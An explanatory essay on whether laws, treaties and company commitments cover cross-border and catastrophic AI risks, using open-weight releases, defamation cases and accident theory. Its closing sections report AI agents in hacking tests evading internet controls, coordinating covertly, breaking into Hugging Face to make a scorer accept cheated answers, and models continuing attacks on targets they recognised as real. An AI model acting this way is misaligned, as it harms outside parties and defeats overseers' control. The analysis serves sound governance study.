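# Does current AI governance cover catastrophic and cross-border risks?

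## The argument and the terms it uses

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards, declarations and company commitments that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is recent. Governments held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. The technology has spread faster, and at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Far fewer countries build these systems than use them. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) place the United States and China far ahead of the rest of the world.

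When a company in one country builds a system that people in a hundred others use, the system may do damage that no single government can prevent or repair. Some scholars and officials conclude that existing rules leave serious dangers open. Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. Companies develop, offer and use AI systems across borders.
2. This makes possible accidents that exceed any one state's capacity to respond.
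3. It repeats one system's biases in many countries.
4. It gives those who shape a system power over what people elsewhere can know.
5. Existing governance instruments do not cover these dangers.

The conclusion is that current AI governance fails to address them.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 can each be true or false independently of the others. Even if no AI accident could overwhelm a competent state, a model that wrongly marks down the same job applicants in thirty countries would be just as troubling, and so would a chatbot whose foreign owner decides what it tells people about an election. The evidence is also uneven. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a team led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge judged that risks to the integrity of information have already caused tangible harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain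 poorly understood. This literature has partly stopped covering bias. Bengio and colleagues included it in their 2025 edition but left it out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability.

Premise 5 needs to be split in the same way because it makes a claim about each danger. Laws could deal well with accidents but not address control over information, and the conclusion would then be true of only one of the two dangers.

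Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a January paper from the London School of Economics, sets out the cross-border part of the argument. Tran counts an AI harm as cross-border when its "impacts, scale, or causal chains" extend beyond the territory of one state. This definition includes some quite small cases. An Australian mayor considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not bring the case to a conclusion, but it raised the question of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, the local firm is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is responsible too. The most severe of these harms are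 catastrophic, which Tran defines as exceeding the regulatory, remedial and institutional capacities of any single state.

Tran also borrows a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly that sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly they require a response. An AI error in a nuclear command system would be complex and sudden, like a financial crash. Persistent bias and the slow erosion of reliable knowledge are complex and gradual, like environmental decline. Sudden disasters push governments to cooperate because the harm from doing nothing is visible at once. Gradual harms give them little reason to hurry, and Tran expects both states and companies to spend too little on preventing them. If that is right, premises 3 and 4 may describe harder political problems than the more frightening accident in premise 2.

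The paper is conceptual and proposes no particular institution. Tran predicts that cross-border harms will become more frequent and more severe, based on the structure of AI supply chains rather than a count of incidents. The argument is narrower than premise 5 because it concerns liability law, the rules on who pays after harm has occurred, which mostly apply only within national borders. Tran also concedes that a slow government response to an AI incident may do less damage than a slow response to a pandemic or a financial crisis, which counts against premise 2.

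The underlying idea appeared earlier in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which suggests that national regulation may be ineffective even inside a state's own territory, because AI products, accidents and misuse cross borders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a similar view among scholars, that states acting alone will probably fall short.

Separate evidence supports premise 5. Wilkinson and colleagues find that most governance efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain cross-border deployment. In November 2026, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request implies that he thinks no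 adequate framework exists yet.

A danger that crosses borders does not necessarily need an international rule. If a state regulates a company that trains its models there, people abroad may benefit too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, and that its success depends partly on whether it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. The absence of a world AI treaty is therefore weak evidence that cross-border risks are not covered. Coverage depends on whether an instrument of any kind applies to the people who could cause or prevent the harm.

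### Models, agents and developers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts them over weeks or months while the model processes billions of examples of text, images or sound. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as summarising a contract or writing computer code, whereas a specialised model might only read handwritten postcodes. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

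Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The distinction matters for law because many companies can build systems on one model. A rule for the seller of a medical chatbot may not apply to the firm that trained the model inside it.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. The World Internet Conference uses nearly the same definition. An ordinary chatbot asked about a faulty program gives advice, while a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can open the files, change them, run the program and try again if it still fails. An agent's mistakes can therefore do damage before anyone has read its output. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI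 models.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies do, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Several laws define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training, while the World Internet Conference defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold, so a company could count as a frontier developer under one definition but not the other. Computation is easier to measure than capability, which has to be tested. Defining the frontier by capability is closer to what people worry about, but the line moves whenever a better model appears.

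A catastrophic accident is unintended harm from an AI system on a scale that overwhelms normal response, though laws set different numerical thresholds. The term excludes deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to design a weapon. A near miss is an event that did little damage but could have done much more under slightly different conditions. Outcome homogenization, the most severe form of the worry in premise 3, occurs when many decision-makers fail the same people because they rely on the same or similar systems. Information control, the subject of premise 4, is power over what other people can find, say or come to believe, exercised through an AI system or its training.

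### Five kinds of instrument

A statute binds everyone it covers. The EU's AI Act is a statute in this sense, although EU lawyers call it a regulation. Its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

A treaty binds only states that have ratified it, and only once enough of them have done so. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international agreement on AI for signature in September 2024. The agreement enters into force only after five states have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United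 Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the database lists no other ratification and no date of entry into force. A treaty described as "legally binding" can therefore go years without binding any state. This one also leaves states some choice about how to cover private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures".

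Technical standards are agreed specifications for how to do something. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

Company commitments are promises that developers make about their own conduct. The main example is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are still voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

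Declarations record what governments agree on but do not bind anyone. The Barbados summit where Guterres made his request ended with one, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it called on governments, companies, lenders and charitable foundations to put more money into helping poorer countries develop their own AI capacity. A declaration can still lead to later work. The 2023 Bletchley summit, for example, led to the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs.

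### Four tests of coverage

Knowing that an instrument binds somebody does not settle whether it deals with a particular danger. Coverage means how far it does so, and it has four tests:

- Scope: does the instrument name or clearly include the risk?
- Duty: does it require someone to do something about the risk?
- Reach: does it bind the actor, the place and the stage of development at which the risk arises?
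- Enforcement: can someone check compliance and impose consequences?

Aircraft safety is a good test case. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres made the same comparison when he told the Security Council that people trust aviation because aircraft makers have to answer for what they build. The example here is a single danger, a cracked engine part that brings down a passenger plane, and four imaginary rules against it.

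| Imaginary rule | Scope | Duty | Reach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers declare that engine failure threatens every nation | Pass | Fail: nobody has to act | Fail: it binds no one | Fail |
| One airline promises to inspect its engines every 500 flights | Pass | Pass, by its own choice | Fail: other airlines stay free | Fail: no outsider checks |
| A country orders its own airlines to inspect, and its officials can ground a plane | Pass | Pass | Partial: foreign airlines and engine makers escape | Pass |
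| Every country agrees by treaty to make all airlines and engine makers inspect, with no monitoring or penalties | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A rule about brakes would fail the first test even if it were strictly enforced and grounded many planes, because brakes have nothing to do with the cracked part.

The reach of the national law in the third row can fail in several ways. The engine maker, the only actor able to redesign the part, may be abroad. A foreign airline may fly over the country's cities without ever having inspected anything. Or the law may apply only once a plane carries paying passengers, which leaves out test flights over the same cities. Each of these has a counterpart in AI. The counterpart to test flights is internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company without offering it to the public. A law that takes effect on public release would not cover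 it.

In real aviation, a state can narrow the gap by refusing a foreign plane permission to land. It has no comparable way to block an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, so the limited reach of national rules is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft.

The tests assess each instrument separately, but how well a danger is covered depends on all the instruments together. The treaty in the fourth row has no inspectors, but if each country enforced it through a national law like the one in the third row, the two together would cover the cracked engine part quite well. Judging premise 5 fairly therefore requires checking for such combinations before calling something a gap.

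A law can also cover a risk without being effective against it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A law that required every developer to run such tests, and punished those that did not, could meet all four criteria for coverage and still allow the release of a dangerous model.

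## What makes AI deployment cross-border

Few people dispute premise 1, that companies develop, offer and use AI systems across borders. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. Only seven countries have a model among the top 200, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, and the Emirates is not one of them. "Cross-border" can mean at least three things, and each creates a different problem for governments.

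### Three senses of "cross-border"

Harm from an AI system can spread from one state to another even when the system is used in only one. Suppose a power company builds its own AI system to balance the national grid, the system fails, and the blackout spreads to a neighbouring country. One company is clearly responsible, but the neighbouring country had no say in how carefully the system was tested.

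People can also use a system far from where its developer made it. If an American chatbot gives a woman in Chile bad tax advice and she has to pay a fine, the harm does not spread to anyone else and only one company is to blame. Her government still has a difficulty, because the engineers who could correct the chatbot work in another country.

Responsibility can be split among several states even when a system is trained and used in only one. A Danish hospital might pay a Kenyan firm to label medical scans, train a program on them, and use it only on its own patients. If the firm mislabels tumours, the only victims would be in Denmark, but a court would still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the Kenyan firm.

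### How systems and their effects cross borders

The simplest way to deploy a model across borders is to host it and give users online access. When a user in Lima types a question, a data centre that the developer owns or rents runs the model and returns the answer. The developer controls the weights, so it can correct the model for everyone at once or refuse users from a particular country. Governments can force such a refusal. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

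A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering its Kimi K3.1 Pro model online on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Until it released them, it could still have changed its mind. By 5 November, anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the original files would not affect the copies people already have.

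Any safety work that depends on the developer therefore has to come before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did some by removing hacking material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the public still received a model much better at hacking, and people with the weights can try to train the removed skills back in.

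Kimi K3.1 Pro's size limits who can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, roughly the memory of eighteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. That is too much for a laptop, but not for a medium-sized company. The chips need not be American, since TechNode reports that Huawei supports the model on its own.

Firms abroad can also fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Malaysia has a service similar to Tran's imagined Southeast Asian medical chatbot. The company Qmed Asia worked with a government health body on AskCPG, which answers clinicians' questions about national treatment guidelines. Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning* describes how Qmed adapted the service to interpret medical images. Qmed had OpenAI's GPT-5 write captions for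 1,676 X-rays, eye photographs and skin images, then trained MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, on the captions. More than a thousand health professionals use the service each month. Two American companies therefore influenced how AskCPG describes medical images, but neither operates the resulting model, which Qmed runs on its own servers.

The GPT-5 captions also illustrate how mistakes can spread through shared data. A mistake in one model's output can become part of another model's training data, and Tran expects harmful data to spread between countries this way. The chip supply chain instead mainly creates dependence. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. A stoppage at either company would affect AI developers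 nearly everywhere.

An AI agent can do damage in a country where nobody has offered or installed it. Someone in Brazil could tell an agent on an American server to tidy up a company's files, and the agent could delete a database in Portugal, even if Portugal had banned the agent. If the agent runs on a model with open weights, the developer also can't shut it down. Moonshot released tools for running agents at scale along with the weights of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

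### Faults in a base model

A base model is one that other companies build products on. Tran argues that its errors and biases spread into many different products and pass through each round of adaptation. Qmed's fine-tuning of MedGemma shows why this is plausible. Qmed used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nearly everything MedGemma had learned, including its mistakes, therefore went into the Malaysian service, and would go into a Peruvian one built the same way.

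Fine-tuning can also correct faults, which is usually its purpose. In *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs*, Lee, Abdul Halim and Goh (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma because general models' captions often lacked clinical detail and factual grounding. A product will probably inherit faults that nobody looks for, but its builders may remove the ones they know about. Tran gives no figures on how often faults survive.

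She contrasts this with cloud computing, in which a company rents storage or processing power in someone else's data centre. A cloud failure can also affect customers in many countries, but they know which provider they pay and have a contract with it, and the data centre is in a country whose courts can act. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has built on it, and a patient may not know which model the chatbot uses.

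The contrast is much weaker for hosted models. A firm that builds a product on GPT-5 through OpenAI's paid interface has a provider and a contract, like any cloud customer. For open weights, free software is a closer precedent than the cloud. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, often without their owners' knowledge. Programmers could find the faulty lines and replace them, whereas a fault in a model may be spread across billions of parameters. Tran is right that such faults are hard to trace and repair, but the problem is not as new as her comparison suggests.

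### The mayor and the medical chatbot

In 2005, Brian Hood, the Australian mayor in Tran's first example, was chief financial officer of a banknote-printing company owned by Australia's central bank, and he reported that it was bribing foreign officials. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the culprits. He learned of this from members of the public, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

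Hood later told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that it was hard even to work out whom to write to in the United States. OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter at first, then pointed to a disclaimer on its website. It eventually corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when asked about him. That reduced the damages he could expect, and he decided he could not justify spending tens of thousands of dollars on a trial. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reports instead that the company quietly settled and agreed to remove the false material.

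The case is cross-border only in that the maker and user were in different countries. Hood and his reputation were in Australia, and a single company was responsible. The border also mattered less than Tran implies. Australia's highest court had ruled in 2002, in a case about an American magazine's website, that people can sue where online material damages their reputation. Wilding (2024), a media scholar in Sydney, mentions the difficulty of fighting a company based in the United States, but also points out that Hood would have had to prove that people other than the original user had seen the false answer. Hood would have faced that problem, and much of the cost, even if OpenAI had been based in Australia.

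Two German courts have since ruled against American companies in similar disputes. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement about a German association that its chatbot Grok had posted on X. The court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German plaintiff, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. The post was public, so the association did not have to overcome the difficulty Hood had in proving publication. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*. Both orders are interim, but they show that a court can act against a foreign chatbot company when the harm is local and the operator is known.

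The medical chatbot is a harder case because it combines distance with split responsibility. With AskCPG, it is unsettled how much of the blame would fall on the two foreign developers, Google for the model and OpenAI for the captions. Unlike Tran's hypothetical, AskCPG has the safeguard that its users are clinicians, who can recognise a bad answer. Google's article mentions no injuries, but it promotes the company's own model and might omit them.

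Both of Tran's cases meet her definition because the causal chain crosses a border, not because the harm spreads to another state. The causal-chain criterion is very broad. If TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, then almost every AI accident has a causal chain that passes through Taiwan, even one in which a Californian company's chatbot misleads a Californian. The definition would be more useful if it counted only actors who could reasonably have prevented the harm. Tran's two cases would still qualify, but the chatbot accident would not.

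### Pauly's grid of risks

Tran uses a scheme from Pauly that sorts risks into four classes by complexity and time horizon. Most of the AI examples below are Tran's, but she gives none for the long-term, low-complexity class, so the example of missed tumours is not hers.

| | Short time horizon | Long time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | Clear victims and measurable losses, such as money lost because of a chatbot's error | A nuclear power accident; a medical model whose missed tumours come to light years later |
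| **High complexity** | A financial crash; a catastrophic AI accident, such as an error in a nuclear command system | Environmental decline; persistent bias; information control that erodes reliable knowledge |

The classes also indicate who might pay. Private insurers can cover many simple risks, and some are already piloting policies for chatbot errors, but governments usually have to step in for the largest losses.

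The grid fits AI awkwardly because the scale of a fault can change its class. One wrong drug dose in one answer is a simple, short-term harm, but the same error repeated by products in twenty countries for three years is a complex, long-term one. Accidents can also develop slowly. Tran notes that small errors may accumulate unnoticed in a long-lived system until a minor disturbance causes a sudden failure. Information control can do harm quickly, since an owner who changes a chatbot's answers in the week before an election may have done the damage by polling day.

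Tran rightly concludes that AI risks cannot be confined to one class, but the same is true of electricity, and the classification grid still works if it sorts particular harms instead of whole technologies. A bigger weakness is that neither axis concerns borders. Hood's complaint belongs in the easiest class, yet he gave up, partly because the company was abroad. Tran says that even simple risks become difficult to handle when courts and standards of compensation differ between states.

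### The objection from concentration

A few states can control a technology used worldwide if nearly everything needed to build it is located in them. Much of what is needed to build frontier AI is concentrated in this way. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI also found from chip ownership data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Data centres are also large and immobile. A government that can inspect them, or cut off their chips, can regulate a frontier model before anyone abroad uses it.

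The United States already uses this power. In November 2026 TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion AI chip lease with the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure. Replacement chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Countries with no chip industry or frontier developers can still block a hosted service, as Italy did. If all this is right, premise 1 is true but does not show that AI is beyond national control, and good laws in two or three countries could protect people elsewhere.

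This reply has some problems. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Chip controls also restrict much more than frontier AI, because most AI computing power probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI. And the states that hold these powers need not use them to benefit anyone else. Malaysia can block a chatbot, but it then loses the useful answers too, and the developer may not think the Malaysian market is worth a redesign.

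The same concentration can support the opposite conclusion. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that when capability is concentrated and technology flows across borders, a regulatory gap in one country could become a risk for the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. The two arguments can both be right: if only a few states host frontier developers, only those states need good laws, but a failure by any one of them puts every country at risk.

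Open weights weaken the reply further, but how much depends on whether the weights have been published. The developer's home state has full control before publication, so China could have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no state can recall the copies afterward. Other governments therefore depend on a decision made in Beijing before the release, which they may have had no influence over.

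Running thousands of agents at once takes far more hardware than running one, so chip controls still restrict large-scale use even when they cannot stop people from possessing a copy. But a single copy needs only eighteen H100s, and 660,000 have been smuggled, so a determined group could probably obtain enough to run one. The group would not have to settle for an obsolete model either. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

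Open models can spread widely across borders. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its model's weights under a permissive licence and offered a free chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that use of DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus and was rising quickly across Africa.

The objection from concentration is therefore strongest for an accident involving a frontier model that its developer still controls, because a known company is running it in a known country. It is weaker for bias, which an old open-weight model can spread as easily as a frontier one. Open weights can even help against information control, because the original owner can no longer change a downloaded copy's answers, although the copy keeps any slant from its training. Qmed's plans reflect this advantage. Google reports that future versions of AskCPG will run inside Malaysian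 hospitals and health institutions, partly for sovereignty.

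## Catastrophic accidents with autonomous systems

Premise 2 concerns accidents. It excludes deliberate misuse and slow structural harm, such as rising inequality, which builds up through many ordinary decisions rather than from a single event. An accident caused by carelessness still counts as an accident, even though someone is to blame for it, as when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message.

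AI agents complicate the distinction between accidents and misuse a little, because an agent can carry out a plan that no person wanted. If a company tells an agent to break into a practice computer and it breaks into a stranger's instead, the intrusion is deliberate in a sense, but no human chose the victim. That counts as an accident here, but it would be misuse if someone had told the agent to attack the stranger.

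### Three definitions of catastrophe

California and New York define catastrophe with numerical thresholds. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act originally used 100 people, as the financial news site PYMNTS reported, but lawmakers later adopted California's figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

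The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires the harm to arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model behaves in one of several listed ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives California's list: expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, and escape from the control of the developer or user. Both laws require the behaviour and the harm together, although the forum's summary makes the behaviours sound like alternatives to the casualty figure. The first item is mostly about misuse, and the other two describe accidents with agents fairly well.

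The phrase "single incident" in these definitions probably excludes a medical model that kills one patient in each of 200 hospitals over three years. The word "property" also makes it unclear how to treat an outage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and one estimate put the cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Most of that was lost business, and the computers worked again once they were restarted properly. If an AI agent had sent out the update, lawyers could dispute whether it had caused a catastrophe under these definitions.

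The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no casualty figure. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. This definition is much broader than the American one, and widespread bias could qualify without an accident. A regulator can act before there are fifty victims, but a company has more room to argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

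Premise 2 relies on Tran's definition, harm beyond the capacities of any single state. This definition can exclude harms that exceed the American legal thresholds and include harms that fall below them. The 2018 wildfire that destroyed Paradise, California, killed 85 people and did more than $10 billion of damage. An AI accident on that scale would easily pass the legal thresholds but would not exceed the capacity of the United States. Costa Rica, however, declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its ministries' computers, and it needed foreign help to recover, although nobody is known to have died.

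That comparison shows that Tran's wording is ambiguous. If "any single state" includes the richest and best equipped, very few accidents will qualify as catastrophes. If it means the state where the harm occurs, many more will, and the same software failure could be a catastrophe in Costa Rica but not in the United States. The second reading is more useful to most governments because they lack the resources of the United States.

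### Why complex systems fail

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also wrongly concluded from other instruments that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably produce disasters of this kind, in which several small failures combine.

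Perrow thought that two properties, complexity and tight coupling, had to occur together. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled when one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. Universities and nuclear plants are both complex, but a university can usually wait to fix a timetabling error, while a nuclear plant's operators must respond to a failure immediately. Extra safety equipment may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Better management may not help either, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow strict central orders, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both.

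In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which had fewer disasters than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. They called these high-reliability organisations. A carrier is strictly hierarchical most of the time, but on the flight deck even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and officers praised people who reported their own mistakes.

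The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The record appeared reliable because no American warhead had ever exploded by accident, but Sagan found a long list of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence of his base, which turned out to be a bear, and sabotage alarms went off across the region. The alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin had been wired wrongly and sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed jets. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

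AI agents are likely to make systems more complex and more tightly coupled. They act faster than people can follow, which removes the time people would need to catch an error before it spreads. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent, and copies that share what they find can combine weaknesses that looked harmless separately. Copies of one model also share its faults, so a second copy will probably make the same errors as the first. This is a problem for any company that uses one copy to supervise another.

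### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to find and use a security flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

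Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
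| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. Testing resumes two days later. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems. |
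| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public. |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline. OpenAI adds that its agents also used four accounts on four other services. |
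| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside research groups publish theirs. |

OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in nine days after it began and a week after it had ended, and even then partly by luck. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own network. Investigators then came across Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had stored. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken much longer to find out about the break-in.

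The first accounts also understated the size of the operation. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*), an average of one every 22 seconds over the whole campaign.

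The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI, and copied four of the company's private code repositories. They also opened five customer datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that these datasets are only the customer content, though readers can easily mistake them for the full extent of the intrusion. Agents also got into an internal database and obtained credentials for other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models that people download from it, which would have been much more serious.

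Published accounts give the attack several different lengths, mostly because they measure different things:

- Two and a half days is the time that the agents spent inside Hugging Face. California's complaint against OpenAI uses this figure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).
- Four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, is the whole campaign that Hugging Face could reconstruct, including the preparations on other companies' services.
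- Six days appears in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It probably comes from the period that the outside investigators examined, 7 to 13 July.

The best figure for Hugging Face's exposure is two and a half days. For judging OpenAI's supervision, a better figure is the eleven days from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, to 19 July, when the company began stopping the tests.

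The explanation for the attack changed too. Hugging Face and OpenAI first thought that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours the agents had already found a way to cheat on every question, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept their answers as honest. OpenAI later added that its scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to beat, so they gained nothing from the attack.

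### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations since April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment.

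In the most serious case, the testing firm invented a company for a model to attack, but the company's name happened to match a real website. When the model could not reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows. In each of four runs, the model identified the target as real and continued the attack. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company unknown to the model. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying it as real.

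Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models believed what it had told them. That is reasonable for most of the runs, but less convincing for the four in which the model recognised that what it had been told was false.

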